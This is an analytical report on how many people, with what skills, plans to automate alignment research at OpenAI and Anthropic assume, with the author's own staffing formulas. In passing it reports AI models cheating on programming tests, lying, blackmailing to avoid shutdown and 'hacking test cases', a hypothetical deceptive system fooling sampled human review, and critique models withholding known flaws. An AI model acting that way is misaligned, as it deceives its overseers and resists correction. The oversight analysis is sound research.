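# How many people, with what skills, the plans to automate alignment research assume

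## What a plan to automate alignment research has to say about people

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and checking whether they do. Several AI developers and researchers propose to give AI systems a growing share of this work. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 goal of building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little or no step-by-step human direction. The usual reason for these proposals is speed. If AI makes AI development faster, safety work at a human pace may fall behind, and a company can buy computers sooner than it can find trained people.

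Any plan to automate alignment research implies something about how many people will remain, what they will do, and what they will need to know. Few plans state this directly, so readers usually have to infer it from other claims, such as the share of tasks that AI will take over.

### From choosing a question to judging the result

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, draws on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. The work they described fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen asked about AI research in general, but an experimental alignment project involves much the same work.

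In an invented example, a researcher suspects that a chatbot answers less honestly when told in its instructions that nobody will read the conversation. She looks up what others have found and decides that the question is worth two months of work. She defines what counts as a dishonest answer and chooses which versions of the instructions to compare. She then spends a long stretch writing code, generating several thousand conversations, finding out why a third of them are blank, and running everything again. She tabulates the answers, sees a gap between the two versions, and has to decide what it means. The model may be less honest when unobserved, or the longer instructions may have confused it. Even if the gap reflects a real difference in honesty, she may learn little from it about how the same model would behave with access to a company's servers.

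The long stretch in the middle is execution, the part of research that carries out a plan, such as writing code, running experiments and processing results. Her decision to spend two months on the question draws on research taste, the ability to judge before the results are in which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.

Tasks also differ in how people can tell whether they went well. The success of a crisp task can be measured by an agreed score or check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A fuzzy task has no clear evaluation criteria, and human judgement of it may be systematically wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a fuzzy task "hard to supervise" when people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. The paper also counts recognising a bus in a photograph as fuzzy, since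 the rule is hard to write down, but people do it reliably. The hard-to-supervise tasks are the ones that make staffing difficult.

A good deal of alignment research is hard to check. Researchers who want to improve a model's mathematics can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. The severity of the problem depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much experimental alignment work resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He is more worried about conceptual work, where the main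 check available is people thinking about it.

### Automation by task

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over. Owen takes three forms of automation from that literature. In full automation, the technology does the task in place of a person. For example, an AI system might run the chatbot experiment from a written description. Partial automation makes the person faster, as a coding assistant does. Deskilling lowers the skill the task requires, so someone with no training in machine learning could run the experiment. Each form affects staff differently, and the statement that AI "does the coding" could describe any of the three.

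In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's alignment effort, whether he pictured AI replacing the team's employees one by one or taking over one type of task that everyone does, then another. Leike pictured the second, and expected people to concentrate more and more on the tasks that AI systems had not yet taken over.

On this view, each improvement in AI changes everyone's week a little rather than removing one person from the research team. The work left to people takes up more and more of their time. The process may end in a handover, when AI systems take primary responsibility for alignment research from people. In the version Bowkis and colleagues sketch, this happens once AI systems outperform people at all the relevant tasks. Until then, people direct the research and use AI for parts of it. Plans differ greatly on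 what people do afterwards.

### How many, in which roles, with what expertise

People who write about automating alignment research tend to treat three questions as one: how many people remain, which roles they hold, and what they have to know. Answering one does little to answer the others. For example, "humans will stay in the loop" loosely describes a role, but it is true whether a company has three reviewers or three thousand. If a company says it will hire forty people, we know the number but not whether they will be programmers or philosophers.

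Automation could also halve a team's size and still make recruiting harder, because the remaining jobs may demand more expertise. In an example from Anthropic's economic research of January 2026, AI takes over property managers' bookkeeping, and they spend more of their time on contract negotiations and dealing with stakeholders, which require more skill. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expects something similar in alignment, where easier execution would raise the value of senior researchers who can set a direction.

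Stated numbers need to be separated from inferred ones. A stated number comes directly from someone in a position to know, such as a company that says its team has thirty people. An inferred number comes from some other claim plus assumptions, and it can depend mostly on the assumptions. Suppose a company with fifty alignment researchers announces that AI will take over 90% of their work. One reader infers a future staff of five, who produce what fifty used to produce. Another infers fifty people who produce ten times as much. Both inferences are consistent with the announcement, because the headcount also depends on how much research the company wants.

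### Two calculations

Both formulas below are the author's own, as are the examples and the table.

The first concerns output per person. Let *f* be the share of human research time that AI takes over, and let *c* be the hours of human checking that this adds for each hour of the original work. What used to take one human hour now takes (1 − *f*) hours of remaining work plus *c* hours of checking, so output per person rises by a factor of

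1 / ((1 − *f*) + *c*)

Suppose a study used to take a researcher 100 hours. If AI takes over 80 of those hours (*f* = 0.8) and checking its work takes 10 human hours (*c* = 0.1), the study takes 30 human hours, and each person can complete 3.3 times as many studies. If checking took 80 hours, there would be no gain.

| Share of research time automated | No checking | 3 minutes of checking per original hour | 12 minutes of checking per original hour |
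|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 80% | 5× | 4× | 2.5× |
| 95% | 20× | 10× | 4× |
| 99% | 100× | 17× | 4.8× |
| 99.9% | 1,000× | 20× | 5× |

In the interview with Filan, Leike said that automating 99 or 99.9% of tasks would multiply research output by 10, 100 or 1,000. If the share of tasks automated equals the share of time saved, the higher figures match the column without checking. With even three minutes of checking per original hour, going from 99% to 99.9% hardly matters, because checking has become nearly all of the human work. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that do not get faster limit the speed of the whole. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that human code review became the constraint at the AI company Anthropic as its Claude models wrote more of the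 code.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the number of people a team needs, which is its old headcount × the multiple of its old output it wants × ((1 − *f*) + *c*). With the figures from the example, a team of ten that wants to double its output needs six people.

The other calculation is for reviewers. The review load is the number of human hours it takes to check AI-produced research at a chosen depth and sampling rate, and dividing it by one person's yearly capacity gives the staff:

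reviewers needed = outputs per year × share inspected × hours per inspection ÷ hours a reviewer works per year

Suppose a company's AI systems produce 2,000 research reports a year, and people inspect a quarter of them for 12 hours each. That takes 6,000 hours a year. If each full-time reviewer spends 1,200 hours a year on inspection, the company needs the equivalent of five full-time reviewers. If the AI systems then produce ten times as many reports, the company can increase the number of reviewers to fifty, keep five and inspect only one report in forty, or keep five and still inspect a quarter of the reports, but for only 72 minutes each. Bowkis and colleagues expect pressure to spend less time on each report, and warn that hurried reviewers will miss more.

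The number of hours each inspection takes is the figure people are most likely to guess, and it varies with the task. A crisp result may need almost none, since a computer can run the tests. For fuzzy tasks, *Benchmarking real work* (2026) describes qualitative human grading as one gold standard, such as asking the maintainers of a software project whether they would accept a change that an AI system wrote. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, reports how long human reviewers took. Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on a batch of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. Four researchers rated each proposal, for a total of about 40 minutes of expert time. These were short proposals, and a finished study with code and data would presumably take far longer.

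The checking in *c* overlaps with the hours in the review load, so adding the two would count some of the same work twice.

### What has to be true for the formulas to hold

Both are deliberately crude. They treat AI labour as free and instant, and they count research output without accounting for whether doubling it would double progress. Owen says limited computing power and diminishing returns might keep faster tasks from producing faster projects. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) introduces a fuller treatment, a paper in which nine economists work through a series of models of how AI may speed up AI research. But most plans give too little information to support a staffing estimate much more detailed than the crude version. That version rests on three assumptions, any of which may be wrong.

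One assumption is that tasks are separable, so that AI can take some and leave the rest intact. Some of Owen's interviewees doubted this, because researchers may need to know the details of an implementation closely to think well about it. Bowkis and colleagues note that work that looks crisp contains many small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results, so handing over the execution also hands over some of the judgement. The time a task takes also doesn't measure its importance. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, estimates that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his field spends on research, and Owen found that high-level planning takes little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. A value of 0.95 for *f* is therefore compatible with people still making every decision that matters, and also with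 people having lost track of why the experiments look as they do.

The output formula also assumes that people can move to the tasks that remain. If everyone on the team of ten with *f* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1 can do the remaining work and the checking, the team produces 33 studies in the time it used to need for ten. If only three can, because the other seven are good programmers with no experience of choosing questions or judging results, the team still produces ten studies and the seven have nothing to do. Leike acknowledged in the conversation with Filan that the people who stay in the loop might need a very different set of skills from those of his team at the time.

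The assumption with the most direct evidence against it is that reviewers can tell good work from bad. Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to compare research proposals. Before any discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of colleagues 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement reached 68% only after pairs had discussed their differences, and only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. Reviewers would have more evidence to judge a finished result than a proposal, and reviewers who agree can still share a mistake. But low agreement does mean that the verdict on a piece of work depends heavily on who reviews it.

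The review formula doesn't include reviewers' skill, so it produces the same headcount of five whether they are perceptive or guessing. In the invented company, those five inspect a quarter of the reports. If they recognise half of the flawed reports they inspect, seven in eight flawed reports still get through. With fifteen more reviewers of the same ability, the company could inspect every report, but half of the flawed ones would still pass.

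## OpenAI's plans, from the Superalignment team to the automated research intern

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, within four years. It started a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, and committed to it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and find out whether people could trust it. That system would then work on aligning a better version of itself, and so on, until the systems were capable enough to work out how to align superintelligence.

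The plan started from a limit on what people can check, which Leike explained two weeks after the announcement to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation that gives career advice. OpenAI trained its models largely by asking people which of several answers they preferred. This works only while people can tell which answer is better, and Leike expected AI systems to become more capable than the people judging them.

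He gave Filan a rough schedule. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques could make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy. By mid-2026 it should have mostly finished building the researcher, which left a year to use it. The schedule depended on OpenAI having a capable enough model in time. The team had already tried using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to help with alignment research and had found it not very useful.

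### A hundred people at most

Leike told Filan that the Superalignment team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year, and probably wouldn't exceed 100 before the four years were up. He expected the rest of the growth to come from AI, as millions of virtual equivalents of OpenAI employees. With 100 people and only one million virtual researchers, each person would have 10,000 of them.

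The hundred were only some of the people at OpenAI who worked on making models behave. Leike said that the company's earlier alignment team had worked on both the behaviour of current models and problems that future models might cause. After ChatGPT succeeded, other teams took over the work on current models, which grew into a project of more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred. The Superalignment team kept the research on future problems, which OpenAI hoped to automate, so its small headcount does not include the people who would look after the models already in use.

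Leike also wanted help from people outside the company. He thought his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it wasn't independent, and that the team would have to convince other scientists that a system was safe to run. He hoped others would develop tests for dangerous capabilities and work out a fair way to decide which values AI systems should follow. A full count of the people his plan required would include these auditors and researchers, but he didn't estimate how many were needed.

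### Whom Leike wanted to hire

Leike divided the team's work into two kinds. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing and running experiments and looking at the results. The second was everything else in alignment research, from choosing a research direction to deciding what to do after finishing a paper. He expected the wider industry to automate the engineering anyway, since the same work makes AI more capable. His team would concentrate on automating the choice of directions and experiments. He thought faster progress there would be especially valuable because experts disagreed so much about what to try.

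Leike hoped to keep an AI system safe by giving it only short, self-contained tasks, such as writing the code for one experiment or suggesting the next step after a set of results, and combining the answers. Filan doubted that a system working this way could choose directions well, because suggesting the next step seemed to require a view of the whole four-year project. Leike replied that people could describe the broader goal in their instructions and train the system by judging whether its suggestions looked better than anything they would have thought of themselves.

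That last judgement takes an experienced researcher. Someone who has never chosen a research direction can't easily say whether a proposed one is better than what an expert would have suggested. Yet Leike most wanted to recruit machine-learning researchers and engineers who had done little alignment work. He expected AI to take over their kind of work soonest, but hiring them fit his schedule, because he hoped that after two years the team would have broken the problem down so far that nearly all the remaining work was engineering. The new staff would build the automated researcher but would not necessarily supervise it afterwards.

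Leike was asked whether OpenAI would still have a human Superalignment team once the automated researchers were running. He said he would be excited to be replaced by AI, but he expected people to do whatever remained after AI had taken over 99 or 99.9% of the tasks. He also wanted some people to keep following, at a high level, what the AI systems were trying to do, even after nobody could understand all of it. He didn't describe the different skills these people might need.

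In an early experiment, a team at OpenAI asked people who couldn't program to find problems in code with help from an AI assistant. Leike told Filan that these people didn't know the right questions to ask, and he concluded that reviewers need some knowledge of the subject. If the same is true of alignment research, a company can't staff its oversight with capable generalists and rely on the AI for the technical knowledge.

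### Twelve minutes a year

The calculations in this part are the author's own. If people spend 2.4 minutes checking what used to be an hour's work (*c* = 0.04 in the output formula), automating 99% of the work multiplies output by 20 instead of 100. To multiply output by 100 with 99.9% of the work automated, people could spend no more than 32 seconds on checking per original hour.

The headcount is even harder to reconcile with careful checking. A hundred people who each work 2,000 hours a year have 200,000 hours in total. If they did nothing but check the work of a million virtual researchers, they would have 12 minutes a year for each one.

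Leike told Filan that AI systems would do too much for people to look at everything, but that people could inspect any piece of work "with some small independent probability", meaning that they would check a random sample. If each of the million virtual researchers wrote four reports a year and a proper inspection took 12 hours, the hundred people could inspect about 16,700 of the four million reports, or one in 240.

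A random sample of that size is very good at measuring common problems. If 1% of the reports had a serious flaw and reviewers recognised every flaw they came across, the sample would usually put the rate between 0.85% and 1.15%. Rare flaws are much easier to miss:

| Flawed reports among four million | Chance that people inspect at least one | Chance that they also recognise the flaw, if they recognise half |
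|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 34% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 88% |

For ordinary mistakes this may be acceptable, because a few bad reports in four million do limited harm. Leike was also worried about deliberate deception. He told Wiblin that his team's basic job was to distinguish an AI system that truly wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are looking. A deceptive system might need to mislead people only once, for example with a report that persuades OpenAI to train its next model in an unsafe way. People could reduce this risk by inspecting every report they intend to act on, but each may depend on thousands of others that nobody has read.

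Leike wanted AI to help with the checking too. In his example, one model writes some code and another points out a possible bug. A person then only has to confirm the bug, which is much easier than finding it. If such help cut an inspection from 12 hours to one, the hundred people could still inspect only one report in 20, and they would depend on the AI to point out the problems it could detect.

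He proposed two ways to test this. The simpler one measures the reviewers' skill, which a headcount leaves out. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work, show reviewers either the original or the altered version at random, and count how often they notice the flaw. The other tests the AI assistant. Researchers train a model to tell flawed versions from sound ones, and compare its accuracy with how often it mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. If the model recognises many flaws that its critiques leave out, it is withholding information that its human colleagues need.

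A test with planted flaws has a known right answer, which real alignment research mostly lacks. Leike acknowledged that the existing experts disagreed about many things and might be wrong, and that their judgements would be extremely expensive data because there were so few of them. Even if reviewers passed such a test, they might still miss kinds of mistakes that no one had thought to plant.

### The end of the Superalignment team

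Under this plan OpenAI would expand its research staff mainly by running more AI systems, so the computing commitment in effect determined how many it could add. Leike told Wiblin that the commitment was 20% of all the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 or had ordered by then. It was for the problem as a whole, and another team might end up using much of it to scale up a method that the Superalignment team had developed.

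The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in May 2024, and within days Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research efforts (Goldman, 2024). Three other OpenAI employees had left before Sutskever and Leike: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information (Fortune, 2024).

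Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the promised 20% of computing power, and that the team received far less through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz, relaying Fortune's reporting, wrote that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. One source said the company had never settled whether it had promised 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, a fourfold difference in how many virtual researchers the team could run at any time. These accounts come from unnamed people, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark Fortune (2024) quoted in August.

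By then OpenAI had lost more of its safety researchers. Fortune's list included John Schulman, another co-founder, and Collin Burns. A year earlier, Leike had named Burns as the leader of research into how models trained on easy tasks behave on harder ones. The team hoped this research would help it predict how AI systems behave on work that nobody inspects. A team that plans to stay small is vulnerable to such losses because a line of research may depend on one or two people. The losses continued through the year. Courthouse News reported that former employee Rosie Campbell testified in the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she left at the end of 2024, after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams.

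This history provides little evidence on whether a hundred people would have been enough, because the team never had the computing power to try and closed a year before the date by which Leike hoped to know which techniques would work. It does show that a company can withdraw virtual staff much more quietly than human staff, since anyone inside OpenAI could have noticed if it had promised to hire seventy more people and hired none.

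### What the research intern does

In October 2025, OpenAI set new dates for automating research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The Information reports that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gave the same dates.

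On 6 September 2026 the company said it had met the earlier target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI system that completes clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

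Leike had expected AI to take over the work in roughly this order, with engineering first and the choice of directions later. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of task and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is limited evidence that people still do the planning, since a plan is short compared with the code needed to carry it out. The survey in OpenAI's later report gives more direct evidence. In November the Russian technology site iXBT reported, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind its recent models, while AI had helped to put those ideas into practice.

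People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over the six months before the September report. OpenAI says that more complex tasks need more steering, so tasks of several days presumably need more of it. It doesn't say how long the interventions took. The number of people a team needs depends heavily on this, since an intervention might be a single typed sentence or an afternoon spent finding out why the results made no sense.

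Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's claim to have met the target, which Fortune (2026) noted was based on the company's own metrics. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its agents' tasks had turned out, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is a reasonable way to measure coding, where a program usually runs or doesn't. In alignment research, it would tend to leave out tasks whose results are hard to judge, which are the ones where people most need to know how well AI performs. The figures also cover OpenAI's whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and OpenAI doesn't give separate success rates for alignment.

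### How much human work the agents save

In November, OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that showed faster progress. From March to October, the estimated share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. According to iXBT, OpenAI cautioned that some of the change over time may come from employees giving the agents different tasks as the models improved.

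If agents succeed at 35% of tasks, the share of its people a team can do without may be lower or higher than 35%, depending on how long the results take to check and how useful the failed attempts are. In an invented example, a researcher gives agents 100 tasks that would each take her six hours, 600 hours in all. The agents complete 35 of them alone. She doesn't know in advance which 35, so she spends half an hour checking each of the 100 results. If she then has to do the other 65 tasks from scratch, she works 440 hours in total, and her output per hour rises by a factor of about 1.4. If the failed attempts are good enough to halve her work on those tasks, she works 245 hours, and her output per hour rises by a factor of about 2.4.

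Half an hour of checking per task may be too low an estimate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If checking takes two hours per task, the researcher who has to redo the failures saves only ten hours out of 600.

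OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means a team of ten would be about as happy with six people and agents as with ten people and no agents. If the respondents were thinking only of output, each person with agents gets as much done as 1.7 people without them. By the output formula, this would mean the agents save 40% of human time after checking, while Leike's goal was at least 99% before checking.

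This is a rough inference from a hypothetical question. The staff may have had reasons other than output to keep or give up colleagues, and a team can manage for three months without people it would badly miss after a year. Their answers also concern AI research at OpenAI in general. Still, the survey is more useful for estimating staffing than figures on how much the agents run, because it covers people and agents together.

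In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. According to iXBT, the November report gives 5.7 per researcher per day, up from 0.5. Agent-workdays count running time, whether or not anyone keeps the output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the September figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

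At 5.7 agent-workdays of running time per researcher, someone who did nothing but supervise would have 84 minutes for each eight hours that an agent ran, enough to read the results and ask some questions. That is far more than the 12 minutes per year in the 2023 plan. OpenAI has so far used its agents at a scale where individual researchers can direct them, so its experience provides little evidence about supervising thousands of agents per person.

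Agents have already taken over some support work at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but fewer people came in 2026. One team stopped holding the sessions and spent the time improving its systems instead.

### The target for March 2028

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, it could set its own research questions, a task that OpenAI's description of the intern leaves to people. OpenAI says the system would still work under human supervision, but it hasn't said how many supervisors there would be or what they would have to know.

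The 2028 date is almost two years later than Leike's schedule for a mostly finished automated alignment researcher, although his schedule always depended on the progress of AI. The purpose has also changed, since Leike wanted a system specifically for alignment research. He thought OpenAI could accept a slower, less capable system that it trusted more, because the system wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products. The system planned for 2028 would advance AI in general, and OpenAI says it can also serve as a safety or alignment researcher. If the same system helps OpenAI keep up with its competitors, there will be more pressure to cut the time people spend checking it.

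Researchers disagree about whether the target is realistic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's own data show AI taking over real research tasks much more slowly than influential forecasts suggest. He finds that the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's benchmark measurements would predict. Four months is a short period, and a change in the tasks that people delegate could distort the trend. In the survey, OpenAI staff said they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One researcher who works on the early stage of model training agreed but was not at all sure that this would remain true for long, iXBT reports.

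### No alignment headcount since 2023

As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have said how large its alignment team is since Leike's interview with Filan. The closest public figure comes from the trial in the Musk case, where Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety. The Verge reported this in its live coverage, which The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reproduces.

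Kolter's 200 include the alignment team and the people who build guardrails, test models for dangerous capabilities, write the rules for model behaviour and investigate problems. He said other teams were continuing some of the Superalignment team's research, but the coverage gives no number for any single group. His figure is not comparable with Leike's 20 or 30, which left out the hundred or more people who were already working on the behaviour of current models.

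OpenAI reported that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work. Agents were taking on more tasks during the same period, so automation has not yet led OpenAI to put fewer people on safety. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and part of the extra work was presumably a response to that. OpenAI did not publish the number of workweeks, so the percentage can't be converted into a number of people.

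## Anthropic's plan and what it reports about its own staff

Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, a revised case for automating alignment research. In 2023 he had expected at most a hundred people to work alongside a million or more virtual colleagues. The new essay gives no target headcount, but its argument depends on which people remain. One of its footnotes and figures Anthropic published later in 2026 give some idea of how much human work AI has saved so far. The worked examples and headcount conversions in this section are this report's own.

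### A model as good as the team

Early in 2025, new AI models made Leike nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues. Some models cheated on programming tests or lied, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By the end of the year, Anthropic's newer models did much better on the company's main alignment test, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike credits fairly simple changes to their training. But he thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can understand what the models produce. He considers supervising models that people can't follow an unsolved problem.

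He argues that instead of solving that problem directly, his team only has to build a model that is as good as the team at alignment research, and that the team trusts more than itself to do the research well. People can check such a model because alignment research is their own field, so they can understand what a human-level researcher is doing. And if people could work out how to align superintelligence, a model that matches them could too.

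That conclusion doesn't help if the problem is too hard for people, although many fast copies of a model might get further than one team. Leike also warns that AI may improve so fast that little time remains. Two other researchers quoted by Transformer see the same main difficulty as he does. Evan Hubinger, who leads a stress-testing team at Anthropic, says nobody has yet seen how current methods cope with systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many current methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Leike's automated researcher would have to be ready before then.

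The claim that people can check the model affects staffing the most, because it requires Anthropic to keep a group of expert alignment researchers. If Anthropic let these experts go once a model had matched them, it would have nobody to confirm that the next version was still as good. The argument includes no estimate of how large the group must be.

### The work Claude took over in 2025

At the start of 2025, Leike's researchers wrote most of their code by hand. By the time of the essay, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote almost all of it. Claude could also carry out standard procedures mostly by itself, such as collecting a model's answers, running evaluations and training a model on examples. Claude tested other models for misaligned behaviour and measured how often it occurred. It also did most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in a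 test.

Most of Leike's list is execution. The exception is that Claude models, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview. He also writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases", meaning it found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem. The interview may measure whether a candidate has good ideas, but the team would need other evidence before trusting the candidate to work unsupervised.

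Leike lists reading transcripts among the things people can do today because they understand models. If Claude does most of the reading, researchers can still check any transcript they like, but they get less practice at noticing when something is odd. They also depend on Claude to pick out the transcripts worth reading.

### If the experts stop doing research themselves

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people for a study of how AI was changing their work. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and that some were concerned about losing skills. These concerns are not a measurement of skill loss, and the study covered engineers and researchers in general, not only those who work on alignment.

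People who have done alignment research for ten years may keep their judgement long after they stop writing code. The greater difficulty may be replacing them. Suppose a company needs 40 experts to check its models' research and 15% of them leave each year, so it needs six new ones a year. If it takes four years of hands-on research to become an expert, and half of those who try succeed, the company needs 48 people in training at any time. It would be paying more trainees than experts, and the trainees would be doing research that AI could do faster.

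The company could hire experts from elsewhere, but that only works if others train them. It could also reserve some projects for people to do without AI. These would give it recent human work to compare with the model's, which it needs anyway to find out whether the model is as good as the team.

Human experts may also be useful because their mistakes differ. In a comment under *Alignment is not solved*, a reader objects that science corrects itself because separate groups make different errors and criticise one another. If one model does most of a field's research, the same errors may appear throughout the field. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. If three replications each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a flaw, the flaw goes undetected one time in eight, but this rises to half the time if the replications share the same blind spot.

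### Decisions about what to study

Leike's priority in 2023 was to automate the choice of research directions. He now says the team would get far more done even if people still made the harder decisions of taste, because those decisions take so little of its time.

He gives no percentage. If taste took 5% of a researcher's time, and AI did everything else without any human checking, each person could complete 20 times as many projects, but would also have to choose that many. A researcher who used to choose six projects a year would choose 120, or one every two working days. Decisions of taste take a small share of researchers' time today partly because weeks of execution follow each one. Without those weeks, they would become most of the job, and the team would have to hire people who are good at them.

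Leike suggests that if models lack taste, Anthropic could train them on examples of good research decisions, or let them try many things, including some that a person with better taste would skip, and then filter the results. The second idea would give people a lot to read unless AI also does the filtering. Suppose one in three projects that experienced researchers choose produces a useful result, but only one in thirty that a model tries does. To get ten useful results, people would have to read 30 reports from the researchers' projects or 300 from the model's. At four hours per report, the researchers' projects would take 120 hours to review and the model's would take 1,200, which is a full year's capacity for the full-time reviewer in the earlier example.

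Models may be getting better at the smaller decisions in research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used internal data to describe how AI was speeding up the company's work. According to a summary by gentic.news, the paper compared what people and models would do next in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project somebody else picked is easier than deciding whether the project is worth two months of work, and the summary still lists choosing problems as a human strength.

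### What alignment managers would give up

The most direct evidence on staffing in Leike's essay is an informal poll, reported in a footnote. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, alignment managers said they were willing to give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

Suppose a manager has 20 people and would rather have 18 with AI than 20 without it. If output is proportional to headcount, each of the 18 must get at least 20/18, or 1.11, times as much done with AI as without. A manager who would accept 15 people implies a factor of at least 20/15, or 1.33. In general, giving up a share *g* of the staff implies that output per remaining person is higher by a factor of at least

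1 / (1 − *g*)

These are minimums, because a manager who agrees to give up 10% might have agreed to more. They also depend heavily on the assumption that output is proportional to staff. If doubling the staff raises output by only 41%, losing people reduces output by less, so AI has less to make up for. The same answers then imply that AI raises a team's output by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.15.

The assumption could also fail in the other direction. Leike credits one colleague, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work on the training data that Anthropic used against agentic misalignment, a type of misbehaviour that then fell to almost zero in its tests. A manager who lost someone like that would lose far more than an average share of the team's output. Perhaps the managers assumed they could choose whom to give up, or were thinking of unfilled positions.

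The footnote leaves out how many managers answered, how the question was worded, how long they would have had to do without the people or the tools, and whether 10–25% covers all the answers or only the typical ones. The managers didn't have to act on their answers.

Even so, the 10–25% range looks low given Leike's statement that Claude wrote almost all the research code. If researchers had spent 40% of their time writing code, handing it all to Claude without any checking would have raised output by a factor of 1.67, so the same work would have needed 40% fewer people. The net saving would fall to 10–25% if people spent 9 to 18 minutes on instructions, checks and repairs for each hour of their original work. Alternatively, coding may have taken less than 40% of their time, or managers may have valued their colleagues for more than the hours they worked.

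OpenAI's research staff gave a median answer of 40% to a similar question in 2026. They had newer models and weren't answering for alignment research alone, so the difference between the companies' answers doesn't measure progress in that field.

### Larger claims from later polls

Later polls at Anthropic asked people how much more they got done with AI, and the answers were much higher. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 research staff was about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, according to gentic.news. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

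If output were proportional to headcount, these answers would be worth giving up most of a team:

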